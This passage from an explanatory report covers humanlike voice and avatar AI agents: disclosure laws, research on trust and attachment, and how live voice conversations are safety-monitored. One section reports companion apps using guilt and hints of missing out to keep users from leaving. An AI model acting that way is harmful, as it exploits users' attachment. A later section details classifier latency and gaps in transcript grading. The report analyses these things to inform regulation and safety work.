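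Newer laws cover companion chatbots, which maintain a relationship with the user over many conversations. Gluck (2026) compares the laws of California, Oregon and Washington in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* describes New York's proposed law, and National Law Review's *Georgia Joins Other States in Regulating AI Companions* (2026) describes Georgia's law.

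| State | In force | When adults must learn that the companion is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | At the start and every three hours |
| California | January 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled |
| Oregon | January 2027 | If a reasonable person would think it was human |
| Washington | January 2027 | At the start and every three hours |
| Georgia | July 2027 | At the start and every three hours |

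Washington and Georgia require hourly reminders for minors. Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep a companion from claiming to be human, even when the user asks.

These laws mostly wouldn't apply to the insurance agent, because they exempt customer service. In Washington, however, the exemption doesn't cover a service bot that sustains a relationship and is likely to elicit emotional responses. Voice assistants in stand-alone speakers get a similar conditional exemption in California and Washington, and an unconditional one in Oregon. A company that makes its assistant warmer and gives it a longer memory could therefore bring it under the law without intending to.

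New York and California tightened their companion chatbot rules for minors in the autumn of 2026. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that a law signed on September 10 replaces California's existing duties toward minors with a much longer list, including risk assessments and periodic notices that the child is talking to an AI. New York's new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, forbids a companion chatbot from suggesting to minors that it is human, is alive or can feel human emotions.

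New York's rule could affect a chatbot's facial expressions as well as its words. An animated companion that looks hurt when a child says goodbye arguably suggests an emotion. As Gluck told the Associated Press in *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, and it isn't clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins.

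China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The draft, as AI Spectrum India summarised it, required providers to tell users clearly that they were interacting with AI and to show pop-up reminders to those who seemed overly dependent. The final version is narrower and covers only sustained emotional interaction, not customer service bots, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*. Latham & Watkins says providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

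Separate Chinese rules on labelling, in force since September 2025, cover synthetic speech more generally. They require an audible label, either spoken words or a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". People can recognise the rhythm by ear, unlike a watermark, but only if they have learned what it means.

### What disclosure changes

The clearest evidence about phone calls comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), a study by Xueming Luo and colleagues with a financial company in Asia. The company called more than 6,200 customers to offer them a loan, with each customer randomly assigned to a bot or a human caller. The bot sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff when it didn't disclose that it was a machine. Disclosing this at the start of the call reduced purchases by almost 80%.

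Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curter with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script. Disclosure thus gave people information they acted on, though it may also have led some to refuse an offer that would have suited them. People are far more used to AI now, so the effect may be smaller.

Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation* (2019). About 700 people played a repeated game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit the other. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate when people thought the bots were human, but this advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a bot.

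Disclosure seems to have less effect on how persuasive an argument is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy. AI wrote all the messages, but some readers were told that AI was the author, some were told it was a human expert, and some saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

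These results are compatible. Knowing that a caller is a machine can change whether people want to deal with it, while a reader can accept an argument without caring who wrote it. An insurance customer who has heard the notice may end the call sooner or ask for a human, but one who stays may find a wrong explanation of their policy just as convincing.

Companies have a commercial reason to delay disclosing that a caller is a bot, since Luo and colleagues found that sales fell less when the disclosure came later in the call. Article 50 rules out this delay in the European Union by requiring the notice at the first interaction.

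## How voices and faces affect belief, trust and attachment

An insurance customer who knows that the agent is an AI may still feel that it sympathises, believe its explanation of the policy, accept the settlement it recommends and look forward to the next call. Each of these reactions can occur without the others, though people often call them all "trust". For example, a customer can grow fond of an agent and still check every figure it gives, or see it as just a program and do whatever it suggests.

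### Four outcomes and how researchers measure them

Attributing a mind to a system means believing that it can think, feel or intend things. Researchers usually measure this with questionnaires. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) averaged 22 ratings of a chatbot's capacity to experience things, its capacity to act, its consciousness and its general human likeness. People rated statements such as "The Replika chatbot has consciousness of itself" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Someone who picks 3 might mean "probably not" or "a little", so these scores are better for comparing groups than for counting how many people think the chatbot has a mind.

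Researchers also use questionnaires to measure stated trust, for instance by asking for a rating from 0 to 10. These ratings are easy to collect, but participants usually risk nothing by giving a high one.

To measure whether people act on advice, researchers have to watch what they do. In one common design, a participant makes an estimate, hears the advice and may then revise the estimate. The weight of the advice is

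weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the customer thinks the laptop was worth $600, the agent suggests $400, and the customer settles on $450. The weight is (450 − 600) / (400 − 600) = 0.75, so the customer moved three quarters of the way towards the agent's figure. That is sensible if the agent was right, so researchers need advice that is sometimes wrong to detect excessive reliance. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants worked through puzzles and waited for a robot to recommend an answer before giving their own. The researcher had warned them that the robot was still learning and might make mistakes. A participant who copies a wrong answer has relied on the robot too much, regardless of how much trust they later report on the questionnaire.

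Attachment takes longer to form and therefore to study. Researchers use questionnaires to ask people whether they feel they need the system and how upset they would be without it. They also record how long people use it and whether those people see less of their friends and family. A half-hour laboratory session couldn't have predicted this kind of attachment in the Replika users who mourned their companions after the 2023 update.

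### Friendliness, competence and advice

Experiments with text alone show how much these outcomes can diverge. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly young adults, type to chatbots based on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of the participants, the researchers varied the chatbot's friendliness and competence, with three levels of each.

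Ratings of human likeness rose by 1.31 points on a seven-point scale from the least to the most friendly chatbot, but trust rose by only 0.60. Competence had a larger effect on trust, which rose by 2.31 points from the least to the most competent chatbot, but it had no significant effect on human likeness. People evidently didn't need to see a chatbot as human to trust it. However, the least competent chatbot was easy to recognize as incompetent. Friendliness may affect trust more when competence is hard to judge. For example, insurance customers often can't tell whether an explanation of their policy is correct.

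Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming looked at advice directly in *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models* (2025). Their 410 participants rated a language model's mental capacities and then had the chance to revise their answers to a task after seeing its advice. Those who considered the model intelligent took more of its advice. Those who thought it could have experiences such as emotions took slightly less. The study only measured people's existing beliefs, so it can't show what would happen if a designer changed them. But it counts against the common assumption that someone who believes a chatbot has feelings will therefore do as it says. (Such a belief may have other effects, such as making people reluctant to switch a robot off.)

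### Adding a voice

The largest experiment on voice, reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), is now slightly dated. Michelle Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 use a simulated language model online. The model answered either in text or in text with speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system".

People who also heard the answers rated the system as more humanlike and its information as more accurate. The voice added no information, so it shouldn't have affected the accuracy ratings. The word "I" also raised accuracy ratings and made the information seem less risky to rely on, but only in one of the contexts tested.

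This is good evidence that a voice can make the same answer more believable, but participants only gave ratings, so we don't know whether they would have acted on the answer. The simulated system also couldn't hold the fast, interruptible conversations that people can now have with GPT-Live. Such conversations might increase the effect or make mistakes more obvious.

### Adding a face

Nick Yee, Jeremy Bailenson and Kathryn Rickertsen combined 25 studies of on-screen characters in a 2007 meta-analysis. Adding a face accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in results. The effect was larger in questionnaire answers than in behaviour such as task performance and memory. Most of those characters could barely hold a conversation, but newer experiments with language models haven't found a large, consistent benefit either.

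In *To Embody or Not* (2025), Wang, Quek and colleagues had 20 students in Singapore solve two survival problems. In each, the students imagined that their plane had crashed and ranked 15 salvaged items by usefulness, first alone and then with an AI partner. In the desert problem, the partner appeared on screen as a middle-aged man and spoke aloud. In the tundra problem, it answered in text. Both partners ran on the same small language model with almost the same instructions, and the students typed to both.

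The students rated the text partner's competence 4.26 out of 7 and the avatar's 3.54. Seventeen students called the text partner useful, and eight said the same of the avatar. Six complained that the avatar gave in too easily, compared with two for the text partner. Wang and colleagues suggest that a face makes flattery more irritating, which is plausible because a person who agrees with everything loses credibility faster than a search box does.

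But the avatar always came with the desert puzzle and the text partner with the tundra puzzle, so the puzzles may explain part of the difference. The researchers also compared six qualities, and only competence differed significantly (p = 0.01). That difference is not quite significant after the usual correction for six comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083.

A face can do better when the task is to get people talking. In *Talking Surveys*, Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2025) had 80 people in the United Kingdom fill in a questionnaire about their personality or everyday memory lapses, with an AI asking follow-up questions. Half talked to a photorealistic video avatar and half typed to a chatbot.

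| | Talking to the avatar | Typing to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 29.3 | 14.3 |
| Seconds spent answering | 15.3 | 22.0 |
| Clarity of answers (0–2) | 1.84 | 1.98 |
| Experience with the agent (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.40 |
| Would rather have used the other agent | 18 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The effect on answer length was moderate (r = 0.40). A randomly chosen person from the avatar group would have given longer answers than a randomly chosen person from the chatbot group 73% of the time. The difference in experience wasn't statistically significant, and the study didn't measure trust. Since the avatar group spoke and the chatbot group typed, much of the extra length probably came from speaking. An insurer that wants customers to volunteer more about a claim might get the same result from a voice with no face.

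Isolating the effect of a face requires comparing two versions that both speak. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this comparison. Ten people with psychological training pretended to be distressed first-year students and talked to an AI peer supporter, sometimes through a virtual human and sometimes by voice alone. Their mean trust was 7.5 out of 10 for voice alone and 7.05 with the virtual human.

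That difference is about 0.28 standard deviations, and the researchers didn't test whether it could be due to chance. The voice-only version used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode while the virtual human came from another company, so the voices and delays may have differed too. The interviews are more useful than the averages. One participant found it easier to talk to "a friendly face", while another liked being able to imagine someone they trusted, which a fixed face prevents.

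None of these studies measured whether people followed advice. In a mixed-reality experiment (de Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues, *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*, 2026), 21 people wearing headsets had three minutes to deactivate a flashing, beeping device. Two virtual advisers based on the same actor gave them contradictory instructions at three steps. One adviser was a 3D character, and the other was made from a depth-camera recording of the actor.

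Participants trusted both advisers about equally, and appearance had no consistent effect on which one they obeyed. They followed the first instruction they heard in 65% of cases, and many switched between the advisers or tried to satisfy both. Their ratings afterwards didn't consistently match what they had done. The experiment suggests that speaking first can matter more than looking real, but it can't show whether a face makes people more obedient, because both advisers had a face and a voice.

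In *More Human-Likeness, More Trust?* (2019), Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp had people solve a cooperative task with an adviser presented as a computer, a virtual character or a human. People rated the more humanlike advisers as more trustworthy on a questionnaire, but didn't take their advice more often. Only the quality of the advice affected how often they took it.

### Why the results conflict

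The studies gave people very different tasks. An avatar can help when people talk about themselves, because that is easier with someone who seems to listen. When people rank survival gear, they want a knowledgeable partner, and adding a face doesn't make the partner more knowledgeable.

The avatars also differed in quality. Some participants in the survey study complained about long pauses, freezing and a head that nodded on a loop, and a few reactions fit the uncanny valley. Comparing a slow avatar with a fast chatbot partly measures the effect of speed, and the result may not apply to later avatars.

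Most of these studies are also too small. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each group. The 2.5% of variation that Yee and colleagues attributed to faces corresponds to a *d* of about 0.32, which requires about 156 people per group. Krajcovic and colleagues had 40, enough for an effect about twice as large. Comparing each person with themselves, as de Souza Cardoso and colleagues did, is more efficient, but their 21 participants could still reliably reveal only an effect of 0.64 or more. A small study will usually miss a modest effect, and if it does find one, chance has probably made it look bigger than it is.

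Novelty can bias results in either direction. A person's first conversation with a lifelike face may be exciting or awkward, and either reaction may fade. In the survey study, 75 of the 80 participants had used conversational agents before, presumably mostly chatbots, which may be why so many preferred to stay with text.

People in different countries may also respond differently. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports chatbot experiments with about 400 people per country. More humanlike design made people see the chatbot as more human, but it didn't raise trust or engagement everywhere. With the more humanlike design, Brazilian participants trusted AI more, used the chatbot more and were more inclined to see it as a friend. The country comparisons were exploratory, so the Brazilian result needs repeating. Even so, an average effect near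 zero could hide a real effect on some users.

### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, showed that people can follow an unreliable robot, even one without a face. In the main experiment, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room, where they filled in a survey. For half of them, the robot made obvious mistakes on the way, such as entering the wrong room and going round in circles.

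While the volunteer was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, now lit up, pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 volunteers, including the 13 who had just watched the robot get lost, followed its directions instead of leaving the way they had come in.

In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed six people to a dark room with no visible way out. Most still went where it pointed or stayed with it rather than going back to the entrance they knew.

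People had reacted differently to a robot in a virtual maze, in an experiment that Robinette and colleagues described in a 2017 paper. Stated trust fell by 53% after the robot performed badly, and most of those who said they had lost trust stopped using it, so a questionnaire would have predicted their behaviour well. In the main experiment in the smoke-filled building, even people who doubted the robot followed it.

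The volunteers may have had better reasons than blind faith to follow the robot. The exit they knew lay beyond the smoke, so it made sense to try another route. The robot's label suggested that somebody had approved it for emergencies, and volunteers in a university building may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe. Similar assumptions lead people to trust real systems. An insurance customer who accepts a doubtful answer from a phone agent may be trusting the insurer more than the agent.

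Later work has mostly built on the result without repeating the experiment. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) treats the tendency to follow faulty robots as established, but notes that many factors remain unexplored because physical evacuations are difficult and expensive to stage. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, ran a physical evacuation with 14 people, but used the videos to predict how people move, not to test whether a robot's earlier mistakes made them less willing to follow it.

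*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) supports the broader claim with a different experiment. Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people decide whether figures in briefly shown images were enemies or civilians, and then whether to fire. When a robot disagreed with them at random, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell. The robot was equally persuasive in the room and on a screen, and the most humanlike version persuaded people only modestly more than the least humanlike one. No real lives were at stake, but the robot's disagreement was random, so following its advice was clearly a mistake.

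### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that measured effects of regular use that one conversation can't show. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. They also assigned each person personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

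| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use per day | 4.35 minutes | 5.56 minutes | 6.16 minutes |
| Total use over 28 days | 2.0 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Loneliness (1–4), compared with text | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5), compared with text | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use, compared with text | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

"Problematic use" means excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life. The last three rows compare people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. A minus sign means the voice group scored lower.

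The results were therefore slightly better for voice, contrary to the common fear that a warm voice makes people dependent. The differences are small. Dependence scores had a standard deviation of 0.73 at the start of the trial, so the largest difference in the table is about 0.15 standard deviations.

The comparison at equal time may also make the voices look better than they are. People given a voice chose to talk longer, and people who talked longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. If the extra minutes caused some of this harm, a comparison that holds minutes constant leaves it out. But the minutes may not have been the cause, because people whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues also found that the advantages of voice shrank with heavy use, and that heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed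 more problematic use than comparable text users.

The three versions of ChatGPT differed in more than sound, so the trial shows the effects of whole products rather than of voice alone. About 47% of the text version's messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Users also revealed more about themselves in text, possibly because typing is more private than speaking.

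On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent less time with other people. The trial had no group that stayed off chatbots, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the same trial, reports that 2,539 people enrolled. The results cover only the 39% who kept up with the daily task. The rest dropped out or didn't use the chatbot enough to count, so the results may miss people who gave up early because they disliked it.

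In a study by Shi and colleagues, the share of participants who would choose to talk to AI about personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9% over the month, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to talk about personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal ones.

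The same team ran shorter experiments in which 944 people typed for five minutes about a recent emotional experience, either to an AI or to a stranger. They said which they preferred before learning which they would get. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

People rated the AI's support clearly above the stranger's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. Another language model rated the AI's messages equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so part of the sympathy people perceive comes from their expectations. Five minutes of typing, with no voice or face, also changed many people's preference. However, the alternative to the AI was a stranger, not a friend, and a change in stated preference may not affect whom people call after a bad day.

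### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to type to Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The ChatGPT trial had no such comparison. Of the 183 people, 155 finished.

On average, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with the word games. But people who started with a stronger wish for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives and were more likely to describe it as positive.

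The researchers tested this chain with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between a first and a last variable runs through one in between. The link from wanting company to seeing Replika as humanlike had a strength of 0.54. The link from there to reported social effects had a strength of 0.30. The route through anthropomorphism therefore has a strength of

0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16

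This route accounts for a little over half of the total link, which was 0.29. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that anthropomorphism is a key mechanism by which chatbots affect people's relationships.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers assigned people to Replika at random but couldn't assign them to see it as human, so a third factor, such as general enthusiasm for the task, could have raised both how human they rated it and the social effects they reported. Some people who played word games instead also attributed humanlike qualities to the games, and the link from that to reported social effects was 0.31, practically the same as for Replika. This may be because people who give high ratings on one question also give them on the next. The first link was specific to Replika, since wanting company didn't make people see the word games as more human.

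The reported effects also didn't appear on the separate social health questionnaire, where people who anthropomorphised Replika more scored no differently. They may have noticed real changes that the questionnaire was too coarse to detect, or they may have overestimated how much the chatbot had helped them.

Four weeks after the trial, participants had also kept up the word games more than Replika, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But the researchers had paid people to use Replika, and those who seek out a companion on their own may be more likely to become attached. The three-week trial was also short compared with the relationships that some Replika users lost in 2023.

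### The charge of deception

Philosophers objected to humanlike machines well before language models. In *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), Robert and Linda Sparrow argued that robot companions would make old people happier mostly by deceiving them about what the robots were. Amanda and Noel Sharkey added in *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021) that robots can deceive people without anyone intending it, because an appearance of feeling is enough to mislead.

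John Danaher disagrees with part of this. *Robot Betrayal* (2020) distinguishes a robot that seems to have a capacity it lacks, such as affection, from one that hides a capacity it has, such as the ability to keep filming after it has turned its head away. Danaher considers only the second a serious betrayal. We judge other people's affection by what they do, and he argues that if a robot is consistently affectionate, there may likewise be nothing false about its behaviour.

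That argument works better for a companion than for an insurance agent. The agent's concerned tone may be consistent from call to call and still suggest that somebody is on the customer's side, even though the insurer decides what the agent is for.

Designers often reply that humanlike interfaces help people who struggle with text. Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025) make this case in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* for a speaking avatar on a trolley that a hospital can wheel to a patient's bed. They argue that typing isn't convenient for everyone and that staff have little time to answer questions. The avatar answers from the hospital's own brochures and displays its words as it speaks.

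The evidence partly supports both sides. In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, speech made information seem more accurate without improving it, which supports the critics. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, suggests how a company could exploit attachment. It examined what companion apps did when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the app tried to keep them with guilt, hints of something they would miss, or similar tactics. In the team's experiments, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, partly because some were curious or annoyed. The apps used these tactics in text, so removing the face wouldn't have prevented them.

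The avatar in the survival task seemed less competent than plain text, and people who used ChatGPT's voices became no more dependent on it than people who typed for the same amount of time. So the critics can't assume that a more humanlike interface always misleads people more.

There is a good case that offering speech improves access. In the survey study, people who spoke their answers produced about 115 words a minute, and those who typed produced 39. Speaking could make a real difference to a patient with a weak hand or poor eyesight. Some participants preferred typing because speaking made them anxious or because they wanted to reread the question, so the benefit comes from offering both.

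There is less evidence that a face helps people understand. Boumans and colleagues had 165 adults watch recorded conversations with the hospital avatar and imagine being the patient or a relative. Participants rated their trust 3.92 out of 6 as the patient and 4.31 as the relative. The study didn't compare the avatar with the same information in plain text or test what participants had understood.

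Noah Schroeder, Olusola Adesope and Rachel Barouch Gilbert combined 43 studies of teaching software, covering 3,088 learners, in *How Effective Are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (2013). An on-screen character improved learning by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 58th. Seeing a speaker's lips also helps people make out words in a noisy room, as William Sumby and Irwin Pollack showed in 1954. An avatar can offer this benefit only if its lip movements are accurate.

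These benefits come from speech, a visible speaker and accurate lip movements. The system can provide them without claiming to care or looking hurt when the patient ends the conversation. A hospital could give two groups of patients the same spoken explanation, add expressions of affection to one group's version, and check a week later what each group remembers and whether they followed the instructions. If the affectionate version did no better, the hospital could leave the affection out.

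## How live conversations are monitored

Suppose the insurance customer mentions that the phone's battery has swollen, and the agent replies, "A swollen battery is harmless, so keep charging it overnight." This advice is dangerous because a swollen battery can catch fire. In a text chat, the software could replace the sentence with a correction. But a correction can't take back what the customer has already heard on a call, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Control a GPT-Live session from your server*.

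Someone reading a chat can reread a sentence they doubt, but a caller has to remember it while the agent keeps talking. The meaning may also depend on tone. "You'll be fine" can reassure a worried caller or brush them off, and a program that processes only the words can't distinguish the two.

Some text becomes offensive only when a voice reads it out. *Ottilie* (2026) describes an AI host that read viewers' messages aloud on live shopping streams. On its first night, viewers sent strings of letters that meant nothing in writing but sounded like swearing. A filter now checks everything the host could say, including viewers' names and stock phrases. At one stage, captions appeared more than ten seconds before the matching speech, so a text record wouldn't have shown what the audience had heard at a given moment.

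### Before, during or after the speech

The safest method is to check speech before anyone hears it. The developer's program holds back the audio, waits for the transcript, runs a safety classifier on it and plays or discards the speech. OpenAI recommends this only for applications that need it, because it slows every reply. The program also has to estimate where a piece of speech ends. If the agent pauses after "A swollen battery is", the program may approve and play those words before the model has produced the rest of the sentence. Discarded speech stays in the model's context, as unheard speech does after an interruption.

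*SentGuard* (2026) proposes a compromise for text, in which a classifier checks each finished sentence while the model writes the next, and users see only the sentences that pass. Checking every token would be faster, but judging fragments makes the classifier's decisions unstable.

Most voice applications check while the agent is speaking, so users hear some words before the agent can be stopped. Suppose the agent says 2.5 words a second, the transcript arrives 0.3 seconds after each word, and stopping the sound takes 0.2 seconds. The ten-word battery sentence takes four seconds, and the classifier can't recognise the problem before the fifth word, "harmless". *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites measurements of between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different classifiers.

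| | Fastest classifier | Slowest classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finishes saying "harmless" | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Transcript arrives | 2.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Classifier decides | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Sound stops | 2.5 s | 3.9 s |
| Customer has heard | 6 words | almost all 10 |

In general, the number of words the customer hears after the harmful one is

n = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ − b)

where *r* is the speaking rate, the three times are for the transcript, the classifier and the stop, and *b* is any delay the developer adds before playing the sound. Without a delay, *n* is 1.3 for the fastest classifier and 4.8 for the slowest. To stop before "harmless" itself, which takes 0.4 seconds to say, the developer would have to delay playback by 0.9 or 2.3 seconds. Holding back the whole sentence would add between 4.3 and 5.7 seconds. Since people start to hear reluctance in a gap of about 0.6 seconds, even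 the shortest of these delays would make the agent seem hesitant.

Developers can shorten the delay by using smaller classifiers. *Safety Beyond the Interface* describes a team that shrank one from 7 billion parameters to 67 million and accepted some loss of safety. Developers can also check the model's hidden states for signs of harm, which may appear before the model produces a word.

A review after the call comes too late to help this customer, but the reviewer can consider the whole conversation and find problems that no single sentence reveals. The reviewer also works from the final transcript, not the provisional one that Uberti and Malkani describe, but needs a recording to hear the tone. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* describes stereo recordings with the customer on one channel and the agent on the other, available for 30 days. Developers have to turn on this storage before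 the call.

### What GPT-Live does when it detects a problem

OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026 with safeguards that check what the user and the model say as the conversation happens. If the safeguards detect potentially unsafe content, they can steer the model towards a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support on the screen. In higher-risk cases, they can end the call. When the subject is self-harm, ChatGPT can offer a crisis helpline, and parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notification.

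After the call, OpenAI uses the same review and enforcement system as for text chats, and can restrict people who repeatedly abuse the service. Hanging up is an obvious choice when someone wants help with a weapon, but someone in distress might take it as a rejection, so the spoken message and the helpline matter more in that case.

Developers who build their own agents can send GPT-Live a corrective instruction, such as telling it to stop speaking and refuse the last request. The model confirms receipt, but the audio may still be playing. To make sure it stops, the developer has to cut off playback and discard any speech waiting to be played.

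OpenAI hasn't published how quickly ChatGPT's live safeguards act, how much they miss or how often they interrupt harmless conversations. Its testers tried to provoke unsafe responses from the model with these safeguards switched off, to see how well its training worked alone. Early rounds of testing led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and it says later rounds confirmed that its fixes worked.

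### GPT-Live's safety scores

The GPT-Live system card compares the two new models with the ones behind Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). Higher scores mean safer replies, up to a maximum of 1.00. The first test used recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations. The second also covered hate and gore, and used difficult prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted into speech.

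| | AVM, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | AVM, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
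| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

Free users get a smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, by default. OpenAI compared it with the smaller version of AVM.

| | AVM mini, real prompts | GPT-Live-1 mini, real prompts | AVM mini, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1 mini, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
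| Mental health | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.80 | 0.96 |

OpenAI graded how safely the models replied, but *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* mistakenly reports the scores as the share of disallowed content that the models flagged. OpenAI also chose hard cases, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that 4% of everyday conversations about self-harm go wrong.

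The choice of real prompts probably favours the new models, because OpenAI built each category around cases where AVM hadn't given ideal answers. Another model of the same ability as AVM would probably do better on those cases. This could explain some of the improvement on self-harm, from 0.89 to 0.96, but the jump on illicit behaviour looks too large to explain that way.

It also makes the fall in emotional reliance, from 0.88 to 0.82, more noteworthy. This category covers conversations in which a user may be coming to depend on the AI for emotional support. OpenAI says the fall isn't statistically significant, but doesn't publish the number of prompts. If each score is the share of safe replies and the two samples are independent, a fall of this size becomes significant at about

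n = (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) × (1.96 / 0.06)² ≈ 270

prompts per model. With 100 prompts, the margin of error would be about 0.10 either way, so the true change could be anything from a slight improvement to a fall of 0.16. The result can't rule out a real decline.

The emotional reliance score on the synthetic prompts rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI suggests that real conversations are harder because they are more ambiguous, have longer histories and include persistent attempts to steer the model. The real prompts seem a better guide to emotional reliance, since dependence can grow over weeks of replies that each look kind and reasonable. OpenAI says it is monitoring emotional reliance over the longer term, which is the right way to gather evidence of such gradual dependence.

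### What grading from transcripts can miss

For the real prompts, OpenAI transcribed the user's recording, generated the model's reply and then graded that reply. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model received the recording or only the transcript, or whether the grader listened to the reply.

A test that used only words could miss a lot. A user who says "I'm fine, I just want to sleep" may be slurring or crying. The model may give the right helpline number in a breezy voice. It may say "mhmm" while the user describes a plan to stop taking their medication, which could sound like approval, and the transcript may not show it.

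Transcription can also weaken a check on the words themselves. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) started with 100 harmless spoken dialogues and made 24,000 versions in which one turn was hateful, deceptive or otherwise unsafe, at five levels of severity. Human raters who heard and read a sample recognised 97% of its unsafe versions. The researchers then had AI judges score each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and measured the smallest drop in average score across the five levels.

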